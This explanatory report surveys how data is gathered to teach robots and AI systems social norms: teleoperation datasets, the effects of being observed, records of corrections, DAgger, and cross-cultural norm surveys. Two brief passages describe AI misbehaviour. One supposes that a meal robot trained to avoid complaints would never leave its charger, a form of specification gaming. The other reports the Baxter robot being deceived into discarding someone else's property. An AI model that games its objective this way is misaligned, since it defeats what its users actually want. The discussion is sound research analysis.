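In teleoperation, a person drives the robot while its sensors record the drive. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* to collect demonstrations of polite driving. Earlier datasets of robots among people were of little use for teaching robots manners. In one, the robot followed a fixed path across a laboratory and never changed its speed or route for anybody.

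Karnan and colleagues used a joystick to drive two robots, the four-legged Spot and the small, wheeled Jackal, around the University of Texas at Austin. The four drivers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, walked about two metres behind the robot. They went out at busy times, including two days when crowds were gathering for football games. They recorded 138 trips, which the researchers call trajectories, totalling 8.7 hours and 25 miles.

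The robots stored laser scans, camera images, their own movement and every joystick command. The data therefore pairs what the robot sensed at each moment with what the driver chose to do, as imitation learning requires. With a worn camera, researchers have to work out the wearer's actions from the video afterwards.

The team also tagged each trip with the social situations that occurred, from a list of twelve. Moving with the flow of traffic occurred in 74 trips, passing a group in conversation in 38, waiting for someone to open a door in 15, and crossing a queue in six. Six examples are too few to learn much about how to cross a queue, and recording whatever happens to occur generally yields few examples of rare situations. The tags also do not show when in the trip a situation occurred, or whether the people in the queue minded.

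The drivers differed in style. Karnan and colleagues used 16 trips by two drivers along the same road, training a classifier on 12 and testing it on the other four. From ten seconds of data, it identified the driver 74.48% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They conclude that there is more than one socially acceptable way to drive the route. That is plausible, but with four test trips, the classifier may have relied partly on how busy the road was on a given day. SCAND also has only four drivers, so a robot trained on it learns their habits.

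SCAND can show which side of the path to take, when to slow down and how to go round a group. It has no examples of speech or gesture, because the drivers did not interact with the crowd. Passers-by also saw a robot with someone walking behind it, and they may treat an unaccompanied robot differently.

Steering robots is expensive, mostly because so little of the time produces usable data. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, from the newsletter insidecm, uses disclosures by the Chinese robot maker AgiBot to estimate that the labour for one usable hour of data costs 265 to 2,244 yuan. Collectors earn 21 to 26 yuan per hour of their shift, so if wages were the only labour cost, one usable hour would take roughly 10 to 100 hours of work. The robot is an additional expense, and one common humanoid sold for an average of 308,100 yuan in 2025. Companies and local governments in China have nevertheless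 set up dozens of centres where young workers in virtual reality headsets and exoskeletons drive humanoids all day, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026).

### Steering a robot with a person at the same table

SCAND's robots moved among strangers who did not share a task with them. Datasets of robots handling objects usually contain no people, so they give a robot arm no examples of waiting for someone's hand to move out of the way. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) includes a person in every recording. Its 10,563 episodes cover 60 tasks and total 164 hours, averaging just under a minute each.

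A person stands at a table opposite a pair of robot arms. A second person, the operator, moves the arms with the hand controllers of a virtual reality headset. There is a camera on each of the robot's wrists, one facing the person from the robot, one on the person's head, and one that records the whole scene. The head camera helps show exactly what the person is pointing at, which is often hard to tell from the robot's side.

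The person plays one of three roles, with 20 tasks for each. As a Collaborator, the person shares a single job with the robot. In one task, the robot lifts the dishes on whichever of two trays the person approaches, so the person can lay a napkin underneath. As a Coworker, the person works alongside the robot, for example sorting waste from the same table, and the robot has to keep out of the way. As a Supervisor, the person directs the robot by pointing or demonstrating, for example to show it which doughnut to fetch.

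At first the researchers gave each pair only an instruction, such as to clean a shelf together with a duster, and every pair divided the work differently. The researchers then drew a workflow for each task, a diagram of the person's steps (H₁, H₂ and so on) and the robot's steps (R₁, R₂ and so on), with arrows showing which steps must come before others. In the doughnut task, the person points (H₁) before the robot reaches (R₁).

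Operators who knew the sequence began moving the robot's arms before their partner had given the cue. A system cannot learn from such a recording, because the images do not show why the arms moved. Song and colleagues therefore told both people to act only once they had seen the other act, and banned any signal that the recording would not contain. The partner also varied how fast they worked and waited for a randomly chosen time before pointing, so that a robot could not succeed by moving at a fixed moment. The operator pulled the arms back at once whenever they were about to touch the partner or something the partner was holding.

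Any team recording interactions, whatever its equipment, should copy the rule about visible cues. If a nurse steps aside because a colleague off camera has called, a robot trained on the clip learns that nurses step aside without a cue.

HABIT covers taking turns, giving way at close quarters and following a gesture well, and robots trained on it worked around people better than robots trained on the same tasks with nobody there. But the researchers wrote these norms themselves, and the robot always gives way because its operators had instructions to do so. Two people sorting waste together would decide who goes first as they worked, perhaps favouring whoever had the heavier load, and HABIT has no record of that. Always yielding is a sensible starting point for safety, but a robot that did so in a busy kitchen might never get anything done.

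A planned study would give the people teaching the robot more choice over what they demonstrate. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) plan to have doctors, nurses, therapists and family carers of older people move a robot's arms by hand over three visits to a house fitted out for research. The participants will choose the tasks on the last visit. The researchers intend to publish the arm movements, video from two viewpoints and recordings of the participants' voices. The voice recordings could be the most useful part for teaching norms if participants explain, for example, why they want a cup handed over in a certain way.

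### Human norms and machine norms

If people held machines to the same norms as each other, footage of people would be enough to teach machines those norms, setting aside the differences between human and machine bodies. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) tested whether people do hold machines to the same norms, using two games that economists use to study fairness.

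In the Dictator Game, one player receives £10 and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. The researchers described all 11 possible splits, from nothing to the full £10, to 1,153 people in the United Kingdom. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half read that the person had left the choice to a large language model. Participants rated each split on a four-step scale, scored from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to +1 (very socially appropriate). They could earn an extra 50p by giving the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm rather than their own opinion.

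Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both the person and the model. But they judged eight of the 11 splits less appropriate when the model made them than when the person did. The differences were small, at most 0.21 points on a scale with steps of 0.67. They were clearest when the model kept half or more of the money for its user, and gifts of £8 or more showed no reliable difference.

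Even the equal split scored 0.20 points lower when a model chose it. Nobody could object to the amount, so people seem to have objected partly to a machine making the decision at all. A better demonstration would not remove that objection, so a robot that copied a considerate person exactly could still seem slightly out of line.

The second experiment used the Ultimatum Game, in which the other player can reject an offer, leaving both with nothing. The 1,505 participants, all in the United States, gave a model that rejected an offer on someone's behalf about the same ratings as a person who did so. They found it more appropriate for a person to reject a model's offer than another person's, but mainly when the offer was generous. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people do not mind machines enforcing a norm of fairness, even though people apply somewhat different norms when machines divide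 the money.

Dividing £10 in a written scenario is very different from carrying lunch to a patient, and the effects might be larger or smaller for a robot. A nurse can wake a patient for a meal by touching their shoulder, but the patient may well not want a robot to do that. The easiest way to find out is to repeat the appropriateness ratings from the gap test with a robot named as the one acting. The team can film nurses for actions that get similar ratings for a nurse and a robot, but for the rest it needs people to steer the robot and show what it should do instead.

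### How being watched changes behaviour

All these methods assume that people behave normally while being recorded. Srigley and colleagues measured how much observation can change behaviour in *Quantification of the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance Monitoring* (2014). Hospitals often send auditors to check whether staff clean their hands. In a Canadian hospital, the researchers electronically counted each use of the soap and sanitiser dispensers and tracked where the auditors were. Staff used the dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight.

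Everyone in the hospital knew the injunctive norm, and people followed it more closely when they were observed, so an observer would have got the descriptive norm wrong. This may suit a developer who only wants examples of good conduct. But it invalidates the measurement for a team that is filming because it suspects that people act differently from how they rate behaviour.

The effect may be weaker for a camera that people wear every day. In *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) studied more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, D.C., and randomly assigned cameras to some of them. They found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints from the public. The officers may have got used to the cameras. But officers without a camera often worked beside colleagues who had one, which would hide some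 of the effect, and rare events such as complaints are an imprecise measure of everyday manners.

A team can check with little effort whether filming changes people's behaviour. It picks a behaviour it can measure without filming, such as sanitiser use or how often a ward door opens during rest hour, and counts it before the cameras arrive and every week afterwards. If the count changes in the first week and then returns to its old level, the team discards the early footage. If the count doesn't return, the recordings show people on their best behaviour, and the team should label them that way.

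### The cost of recording whole lives

Long recordings give people time to forget the camera and follow the same person from one setting to another. *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* (2024) proposes an extreme version, in which volunteers would film all their waking hours for five years and developers would train a model to predict what a given person does next from everything recorded before. It argues that text leaves out most of the thinking behind it, while years of first-person video would leave a model far fewer ways to be wrong about how people think.

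Recording everyday behaviour is attractive for teaching norms because it would cover many social settings. The recordings would show how the same volunteer adjusts their behaviour at work, with their in-laws and occasionally at a funeral. The proposal's budget is surprisingly small.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Footage | 1,000 people × 14 hours × 365 days × 5 years | 25.55 million hours |
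| Storage needed | 25.55 million hours × 3 gigabytes | about 77 petabytes |
| Disks | 77,000 terabytes × $10 | $770,000 |
| Cameras | 1,000 × $300 | $300,000 |
| Organisation | recruiting and logistics for 5 years | $300,000 |
| Total | | $1.37 million |

The proposal gives the total as $1.373 million, apparently because of a small addition error. Either figure comes to about five cents per hour of footage.

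Several budget items look too low. The budget for organisation is 60 dollars a year per volunteer, which has to cover recruitment, broken equipment and answering questions about what volunteers may film. The disks hold one copy of the footage, and a second would push the total past 2 million dollars. The volunteers are unpaid, and paying them 20 yuan an hour, the rate that Scroll reports for a woman in China who films her housework, would add about 73 million dollars. If a fifth of the volunteers dropped out at the end of each year, the footage would shrink to about 17 million hours. The proposal also does not specify how much of their lives volunteers could leave unfilmed before the data lost its value. People would probably switch the camera off for arguments, illness and visits to the bathroom, where norms are strict and examples are scarce.

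Still, the budget leaves out the largest cost, which is sorting, checking and describing the raw video before anyone can train on it. One estimate puts this work at 500 to 700 yuan an hour, compared with about 100 yuan for filming. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) attributes the estimate to the newsletter ChinaTalk, which got it from one unnamed industry expert. At that rate, 25.55 million hours would cost 12.8 to 17.9 billion yuan, or 1.8 to 2.6 billion dollars at about 7 yuan to the dollar. That is more than a thousand times the proposal's whole budget.

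One anonymous estimate is weak evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with the market price that Yi found. Companies could hardly sell footage for 100 to 300 yuan an hour if preparing it always cost 500. The expert may have had custom orders in mind, since EconoTimes describes buyers who dictate the lighting, the background and the exact movements. Norm footage would need more human judgement about what was happening, though no finger tracking. Even at the market price, 25.55 million hours would cost between 365 million and 1.1 billion dollars.

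Most of that money would go on hours in which nothing social happens. A commenter on the proposal objected that most video contains so little information that a text description could replace it. That is fair for footage of an afternoon at a desk, but text is a poor substitute where distance and timing matter. If software first picked out the moments when people meet, wait for or interrupt each other, and these made up 1% of the footage, processing them at the expert's rate would cost 18 to 26 million dollars. A team that only wants to know when to interrupt a nurse in Porto could start from that norm instead, film 50 hours on the ward and, at 700 yuan an hour, prepare all of it for about 5,000 dollars.

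## Recording corrections

Footage of well-behaved people cannot show whether they are obeying a prohibition or simply do not want to do what it forbids. A correction can help distinguish the two, but people leave many corrections unsaid or complain later to someone else.

### Why demonstrations leave a rule uncertain

An invented example shows roughly how strong each piece of evidence is. Suppose a system starts from even odds and has to work out from recordings of a train carriage whether there is a rule against phone calls. If there is a rule, a passenger makes no call with probability .99. If there is none, the probability is still .95, because most passengers have nobody to ring.

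Each quiet passenger multiplies the odds in favour of a rule by .99 ÷ .95, or about 1.04, so twenty of them bring the probability of a rule to about .70. Then somebody makes a call, which is five times as likely without a rule (.05) as with one (.01), and the probability drops to .31. The other passengers' reaction matters a great deal. Suppose the probability that someone reproaches the caller is .2 if there is a rule and .01 if there isn't.

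| Evidence so far | Odds for a rule | Probability of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | .50 |
| 20 quiet passengers | 2.28 to 1 | .70 |
| The same, then one call | 0.46 to 1 | .31 |
| The same, and someone reproaches the caller | 9.13 to 1 | .90 |
| The same, but nobody reacts to the call | 0.37 to 1 | .27 |

If nobody made a call, it would take 54 quiet passengers to reach .90. Silence after the call changes little, because four in five calls would draw no comment even if there were a rule.

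Passengers' silence is even weaker evidence of a rule against singing when singing would be pointless anyway. Suppose 99 in 100 passengers don't sing, whether or not there is a rule. Seeing a thousand passengers who don't sing then leaves the probability of a rule at .50, while seeing one singer reproached raises it to .95.

A team needs a realistic figure for how often people speak up, because all of this depends on it. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* reports a field experiment in which passengers reprimanded a norm violator in 14% to 15% of 404 observations. If the example used .15 instead of .2, the reproach would raise the probability to .87 instead of .90. The passengers were no more likely to speak up about a large violation than a small one, although the large one made them angrier and they thought it deserved a stronger reprimand. The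 frequency of corrections is therefore a poor measure of how much people care about a norm.

### How people correct each other

Outside experiments, the best evidence on how often people correct each other comes from a diary study. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, sent 257 people in the Netherlands a short survey every evening for two weeks. Participants reported whether anyone had done something wrong that day, to them or to somebody else, and what they had done about it. They completed 2,888 surveys and reported at least one violation in 43% of them.

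Participants had confronted the offender in 35.4% of cases, told someone else about it behind the offender's back in 44.1%, and avoided the offender in 34.8%. Some did more than one of these. When they had been physically present, confrontation rose to 42.6%, about as common as gossip. Even then, they said nothing to the offender in more than half of cases, and a video of those cases would have made it look as if nobody minded.

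People express some of their disapproval after the offense. In follow-up surveys 7 to 14 days later, participants reported telling someone else about it in 45.4% of cases and confronting the offender in 24.9%. A recording on a hospital ward that ends when a visitor leaves will miss what the nurses say about the visitor at lunch.

Molho and colleagues also found that participants were more likely to confront an offender when they themselves were the victim, when they valued the offender more, and when they had more power than the offender. The more morally wrong they thought the act was, the less likely they were to confront the offender and the more likely they were to gossip or keep away, probably because they feared retaliation, as the researchers suggest.

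People rarely correct those senior to them, which seriously biases a training set of corrections. On a hospital ward, a senior doctor may correct a student ten times a day, while nobody corrects the senior doctor. A system trained only on these corrections would learn that senior doctors may interrupt people and students may not. That could accurately describe how people on the ward behave, but the nurses' private complaints would show that they disapprove. Each recorded correction should therefore include who gave it, who received it and the relationship between them.

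The diary also has weaknesses. The participants decided what counted as wrong, and being asked every evening may have made them more alert to it. They were also told to report the most important incident, so the study surely misses most small corrections, such as a look across the table or a murmured "other side".

### Corrections in recorded conversation

Recordings of ordinary conversation capture many of these small corrections. IDS Mannheim's *Parallel European Corpus of Informal Interaction* (2026) contains 83 recordings of 254 people, nearly 77 hours, in German, English, Italian and Polish. Two cameras filmed families at weekend breakfasts, friends and relatives playing board games, and friends on long car journeys. Linguists completed the collection as part of a project on norms, rules and morality. They consider these settings well suited to the subject because people there routinely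 deal with broken norms: parents correct children at breakfast, players enforce the rules of a game, and friends in a car complain about other people's behaviour.

*A coding scheme for (dis)approval-relevant events involving the direct social sanctioning* (Küttner, Kornfeld and Zinken, 2023) is a manual for finding corrections in recordings. Coders look for sequences in which one person does something, a second person treats it as unacceptable, and the first person reacts. They start at a random point early in a recording and collect every such sequence until they have 15. They then note the timing, wording, gestures and response in each. They include playful and friendly corrections, but leave out gossip and complaints about earlier occasions.

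In one example, four people are playing the board game Catan. Gabriel draws a card, announces that it lets him build two roads for free, and reaches for the pieces. Gerald tells him to wait because he can't play the card until the next round. Gabriel says "oh I see" and puts the piece back. When another player checks, Gerald states the rule in general terms. These few seconds of recording include the wrong act, the rule behind the objection and the repair, all of which would be missing from a demonstration of four people playing correctly.

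Corrections during board games are unusually explicit because the games have written rules, while people leave more unsaid at breakfast. Kornfeld (2023), in *Syntactic complexity of sanctioning turns across European languages*, quotes a father who says his child's name, waits 1.3 seconds, says that he would like to have breakfast, and asks the child to stop climbing on his chair. The words alone don't show whether the norm applies to all chairs, this chair, or any chair while somebody is eating.

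Searching transcripts for words like "must" or "can't" would miss most corrections. *'Can' and 'must'-type modal verbs in the direct sanctioning of misconduct* (Zinken, 2023) reports first results in which only 10% to 20% of sanctioning episodes contain such verbs. Speakers use other forms, such as a German phrase meaning "no smacking", said to someone eating noisily. Finding corrections in a large archive will require people, or a model checked against people, to look at the whole exchange.

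Corrections also differ in how much they teach. Rossi, Zinken and colleagues marked every correction in the family and friend recordings, and they distinguish directive corrections, which aim to change what someone is doing, from moralizing ones, which criticise or ridicule. "Pass it the other way" would be directive, and "well, that was greedy" would be moralizing. People tend to fix their behaviour immediately after a directive correction, so the recording usually shows the right behaviour as well as the wrong one. Moralizing corrections often come too late to put things right, and lead to excuses or arguments. They still show that the act was wrong, but someone else has to supply the right behaviour.

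The absence of a correction needs as much care as a correction. Stivers, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *To err is human but to persist is diabolical*, studied 103 moments in American and Italian conversations when somebody broke an expectation about how to respond, for instance by ignoring a question or turning down an offer. When the person gave no explanation, others reproached them in 55 of 69 cases, or 80%. When the person explained, others reproached them in 7 of 34, or 21%. The contrast is large, but these percentages don't measure how common reproaches are in general, because the researchers deliberately collected extra cases that contained one.

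In one recording, a student was asked whether she had gone to an event. She said she hadn't, because she was writing a paper, and her friend carried on with the conversation. In another, a driver turned up the radio while his girlfriend was talking. She waited about half a second, apparently to see whether he would turn it down, and then said "hey". If a training set dropped the student's explanation and kept only her "no" and the friend's lack of objection, a machine could learn that a bare "no" is good enough. A clip of the driver that started at the "hey" would leave out both the offence and the half-second wait.

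The corpus is open to registered users for research and university teaching, as Lindenfelser (2026) announced in *Publication of the Parallel European Corpus of Informal Interaction (PECI)*. Users can download the transcripts but can only stream the video, so the corpus is good for learning how to find and code corrections but less practical as a source of training footage for a company's robot.

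### How long to record

The length of recording needed depends on how rare the correction is. Suppose a certain kind of correction occurs once per 500 hours on average, at random times. The chance of recording none in t hours is e^(−t/500). For a 95% chance of recording at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives t = 500 × ln 20, or about 1,500 hours. At any rate of occurrence, a 95% chance requires recording for about three times the average gap between corrections.

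The studies above give two rough estimates of how often people correct each other in real life. In their manual, Küttner and colleagues expect coders to find 15 corrections in a typical recording, and the recordings average 56 minutes, so people at breakfast or a board game correct each other at least once every four minutes or so. In the Dutch diaries, participants reported confronting someone roughly once per 100 waking hours. The diary rate is much lower mainly because the diaries left out small corrections.

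| Kind of correction | Average gap | Recording for a 95% chance of one | Average recording for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any correction at breakfast or a game | 4 minutes | 12 minutes | 7 hours |
| A confrontation worth reporting in a diary | 100 hours | 300 hours | 10,000 hours |
| A rare one, such as a reproach for a call at a bedside (invented) | 500 hours | 1,500 hours | 50,000 hours |

Recording 1,500 hours of footage without a robot would cost 150,000 to 450,000 yuan (roughly 21,000 to 64,000 dollars) at the Chinese market price of 100 to 300 yuan an hour, and might capture only one event. One event would not be enough to tell whether the reproach was typical. Corrections also cluster, since some families argue often and others hardly speak, so it is safer to record many groups briefly than one group for months.

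A team can often record more corrections by going where mistakes are common. Newcomers break norms they don't know yet, so a nurse's first week on a ward should contain far more corrections than the fifth year. The team can also have an actor break the norm, as in the experiment with passengers, though people who find out the breach was staged may be less forgiving than the statistics suggest.

Diaries are the cheapest way to learn about rare corrections and the ones people keep to themselves. Molho and colleagues paid participants an average of €49.35 and received descriptions of 1,468 violations, or less than €9 per violation before staff costs. A diary entry has no footage of distance or timing, but a team that is already filming could send everyone on the ward one question each evening, asking whether a person or the robot did anything that bothered them but that they let pass. Matching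 the answers to the day's footage would give the team usable labels for some of the moments when nobody objected.

### Correcting a machine

People may be more willing to correct a machine than a person, because a machine cannot take offence or retaliate. A machine can also record its own side of the exchange. Suppose a robot delivering meals on a hospital ward enters a room while a doctor is explaining a diagnosis to a patient. A nurse could correct it in several ways, each producing different data.

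Pressing the stop button is quick and needs no training. It records when something went wrong, but not what the robot should have done, or whether the problem was that it interrupted a conversation or moved too fast. If a nurse instead takes over the controls, backs the robot out and has it wait beside the door, the recording includes the better action. When the robot is holding out a cup too close to someone's face, the easiest correction is to push its arm away. Sensors in the joints can measure the direction and force of the push, as long as the control software doesn't treat it as a disturbance and move the arm back.

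A spoken correction can include the reason. If the nurse says "Not while the doctor's talking," the developer learns when the act is wrong, which they could otherwise work out only from many takeovers. Finally, the nurse could rate the robot's visit at the end of the shift. This interrupts nobody, but a score of two out of five for a ten-minute visit doesn't show which ten seconds went wrong.

People take time to react, so a correction always comes some time after the mistake. The robot should keep a running record of what it sensed, planned and did, and save at least the half-minute before each intervention. It should also log the times when someone was close enough to intervene and didn't. Without those records, nobody can estimate how often people let mistakes pass, and the train carriage calculation showed how much depends on that figure.

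### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Correcting a machine also addresses a well-known weakness of imitation learning. A system trained on demonstrations makes a small mistake and ends up in a situation the demonstrators never encountered. With no examples to follow there, it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from its training data. Engineers call this compounding error. Demonstrations of social norms contain especially few examples of recovering from mistakes, because considerate people seldom barge in on a doctor and so rarely show how to back out again.

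If a system has a .01 chance of slipping at each step of a 100-step task, and gets every remaining step wrong after a slip, it will get 37 steps wrong on average. In a 200-step task the average is 114, so doubling the length roughly triples the number of errors. If the system recovered immediately after each slip, the averages would be one and two.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a method that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011 to supply the missing examples.

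1. A person demonstrates the task, and the developer trains a first version of the system on the demonstrations.
2. The system attempts the task and records the situations it gets into, including those that follow its mistakes. In early rounds, the person may steer for part of the time.
3. The person labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken there.
4. The developer adds the new labels to all the earlier data, trains the system again on everything, and returns to step 2.

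When the robot attempts the task itself, it will enter the sickroom at the wrong moment, and the person labels that situation "stop, back out, wait by the door". After a few rounds, the training data resemble the situations the robot meets when it acts by itself, so it has examples of what to do after a mistake. The number of errors then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, whereas with ordinary imitation it can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the length.

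This holds only if a mistake is easy to recover from. A robot that wakes a patient can't undo the mistake by backing out of the room. Where such mistakes are possible, the early rounds should take place in a simulator. Malle and colleagues similarly plan to move from games to virtual reality before using a physical robot.

The labelling in step 3 is also awkward because few people can look at a picture from a robot's camera and give the right joystick angle, though they could easily drive the robot out of trouble. Many teams therefore have a supervisor watch the robot and take over only when it goes wrong. This produces natural corrections in the situations where the robot needs them, but the data depend on what the supervisor notices and tolerates.

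Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, used this kind of data for π*0.6, a model it presented in November 2025. The model learned from demonstrations, from its own attempts, and from corrections by people who took over when it made a mistake. Robots running it made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, the training more than doubled the work the robot completed in a given time. That gain came from the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the corrections contributed. The tasks tested skill more than manners, but the same controls would record a takeover for rudeness if supervisors were told to step in for it.

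### A robot that learned who owns what

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes an early robot that learned norms about other people's belongings from corrections. The robot, a two-armed Baxter, was programmed to clear a table. When it picked up a red object to throw away, a researcher said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot learned from this sentence that the object belonged to the researcher, that it must not throw the object away, and that the researcher's ownership was the reason. It then finished clearing the table without touching the other red objects, which it correctly predicted were also the researcher's.

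The software stores general rules, permissions for particular objects, and the probability that each person owns each object. It estimates ownership from an object's position, its colour and how recently each person handled it. If it calculates a 75% probability that a wallet belongs to someone, and a rule forbids throwing away owned things, it assigns a 75% probability that throwing the wallet away is forbidden. The user sets the threshold that determines whether it goes ahead.

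A correction can mean that the robot has the wrong rule, or that it has the right rule and the wrong facts. If someone stops the robot from throwing away a cup it had listed as unowned, the cup may have an owner, or there may be a rule about cups. Tan and colleagues used a rough test to choose between these explanations. When more than 10% of the permissions people had given conflicted with the current rules, the program looked for new rules. Otherwise it kept the rules and changed its estimate of who owned the object.

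The main test was a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people, each of whom owned five blocks. The program had to collect all the blocks, or throw them all away, except where an unknown rule forbade it. It made about 6.3 mistakes on each task. A program that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75 mistakes when collecting and 15 when throwing away. The program learned quickly from 20 examples, but the developers had already given it the concepts it needed, such as ownership, colour and area. The physical robot appeared only in a video demonstration.

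The simulated people also corrected every mistake, and the program counted each uncorrected act as approved. But in the Dutch diaries, real people who were present confronted the offender less than half the time. If a household corrected its robot at that rate, more than half of the robot's mistakes would be recorded as examples of good conduct.

In the same demonstration, a second person told the robot to throw away an object that belonged to the first, and the robot refused and apologised. The second person then claimed to be the only owner, and the robot threw the object away. A system that learns from whatever people tell it also learns from people who are mistaken or lying, so it needs to estimate how much to trust each person.

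### Written corrections

Corrections are easiest to collect in bulk as text. *ProsocialDialog* (2022) is a set of 58,000 conversations in which someone says something unethical, biased or otherwise harmful and the reply steers them towards better behaviour. People and a language model wrote the material together. The set includes 160,000 different rules of thumb that support the replies, and 497,000 labels for how safe a remark is, with written reasons. A chatbot trained on the set gave more socially acceptable replies than other leading chatbots of the time.

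The rules and reasons are its most useful part, since spoken corrections often leave them out. But its corrections show how a machine should respond to a person's bad behaviour, which is the reverse of those on the ward. They were also written for the purpose, so they don't show when real people speak up. A chatbot that imitated them too closely might comment on every lapse, where most people would let many go. Language models already overestimate how often people confront each other, and training them on more written confrontations could make that worse.

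Records from actual use would avoid this problem, which is the appeal of Worley's proposal to let people give feedback while they use an assistant. But they bring back the problem of silence, because a user who gets a tactless answer may rephrase the question or close the window, and neither is clearly a correction.

### Learning bad norms from disapproval

People disapprove of many harmless things. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, an essay by a self-described non-expert, considers a scheme in which feedback from all users continually adjusts an AI model. Different communities could have their own versions, and feedback from humanity as a whole would keep these within limits. The essay objects that popularity does not make a view right. A model that learns from majority reactions could come to treat unpopular opinions as errors and put pressure on the people who hold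 them.

The evidence on who corrects whom strengthens this objection. People confront others more readily when they have power over them, so corrections may not even reflect a majority's view. In a care home where staff talk about residents as if they weren't in the room, a robot that addresses a resident directly might please the resident but annoy the staff. If only the staff complain, the robot would learn to ignore residents. A model trained to predict disapproval would have the same problem if its examples came from the staff.

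A system trained only to avoid complaints may also do so in ways nobody intended. For example, the meal robot would get the fewest complaints if it never left its charging station.

One reply is to rely on values that nearly everyone shares. A commenter on the essay argues that an AI could follow these values, such as fairness, while being honest and obeying the law. The essay's author largely accepts this as a practical strategy, but points out that these are still particular values and that developers should say so. For everyday norms, shared values can rule out some behavior but give little guidance on the rest. Agreement that fairness is desirable would count against the care home's habit, but it won't settle whether visitors may sit on a bed.

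The essay suggests rewarding a model for recognising that a view is controversial and acknowledging the other side, without rewarding or penalising the views themselves. This suits a chatbot discussing whether it is wrong to eat meat, but a robot at a bedside has to choose one action and can't acknowledge both sides in what it does.

Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020), a research agenda for AI alignment, considers how machines could learn from feedback that may be wrong. People teach each other to use language correctly although nobody has a complete definition of correct usage, and some of their corrections are wrong. Demski wants systems that can learn in the same way. They would treat any piece of feedback as possibly mistaken, revise their interpretation of earlier feedback as they learn more, and accept feedback on how they reach their conclusions. The agenda focuses more on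 what such a system should do than on how to build one.

In the train example, suppose the person who objects to the call is a habitual complainer, who reproaches callers with probability .15 even where there is no rule. The reproach then raises the probability of a rule from .31 to only .38, instead of to .90. To make that adjustment, the system needs to know who complained and how that person usually behaves.

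If a whole community sincerely demands something unjust, better inference will only make the system learn the unjust norm more accurately. Developers have to decide separately which norms the machine should follow, and set limits that no amount of disapproval can change. They can do this later only if the records show who gave each correction, its target and any reason given, because they cannot remove the complaints that came from prejudice if all they have is a count.

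## Choosing whose behaviour to record

A machine that learns from recordings picks up the norms of the people in them. A sample is representative when it matches the population researchers want to learn about, which for norm data is the people the machine will work among. A team building a robot for a hospital ward in Porto needs to cover the people on such wards, the places where the robot will be used, the situations that arise there and the roles people play, but it does not need to represent humanity as a whole.

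A sample can be varied in one respect and too narrow in another. A team training a hospital robot could record patients of every age and background, but all on one unusually relaxed ward. It could film on ten wards, but only on weekday mornings, and miss what people do at night or at a deathbed. Or it could film around the clock with cameras worn only by nurses, and the robot would learn how close a nurse may come to a patient, which may not suit a robot.

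Roles are probably the easiest detail to forget when recording behaviour. Simpson, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *How norms depend on the presence and status of observers*, analysed survey answers from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Respondents found behaviour they accepted in private less acceptable when others were present, and even less acceptable when those others had higher status. Both effects appeared across cultures, though the effect of being observed varied more between societies. A machine trained on a clip of two nurses joking in a corridor will therefore learn the wrong norm if the records omit that no patient or senior doctor was nearby.

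### The Global Study of Everyday Norms

Simpson and colleagues' data came from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, the survey that Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling also used to test language models. It is probably the largest study of everyday norms so far, and it gives the best available indication of how much a collector loses by recording in too few countries or situations. Kimmo Eriksson, Pontus Strimling and more than a hundred other researchers published the main results in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025).

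Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 adults in 90 societies took the survey, nearly all of them online. It combined 15 behaviours with ten situations. The behaviours were arguing, laughing, cursing, kissing, crying, singing, talking, flirting, listening to headphones, reading a newspaper, bargaining, eating, resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. The situations were a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a park, a city pavement, a bus, a cinema and a party. Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from −2.5 to +2.5 and averaged them within each society. An average is based on ratings from about 54 people, but the number ranges from 1 to 217.

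Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* reports that norms varied far more between situations than between societies. For example, people all over the world consider headphones inappropriate at a funeral but fine on the street. If this holds for the norms a team cares about, recording ten more situations in one country will usually teach a machine more than recording the same situation in ten more countries.

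The differences between societies were small but followed a pattern. Participants answered nine dilemmas, such as whether it is right to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin when they must do one or the other. Societies that put the protection of individuals above loyalty, authority and purity scored higher on what the researchers call individualistic morality. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each extra point was associated with ratings that were 0.28 points more permissive on average. The predicted gap in ratings between Ethiopia and Sweden is therefore about 0.9 points on a scale that spans five points.

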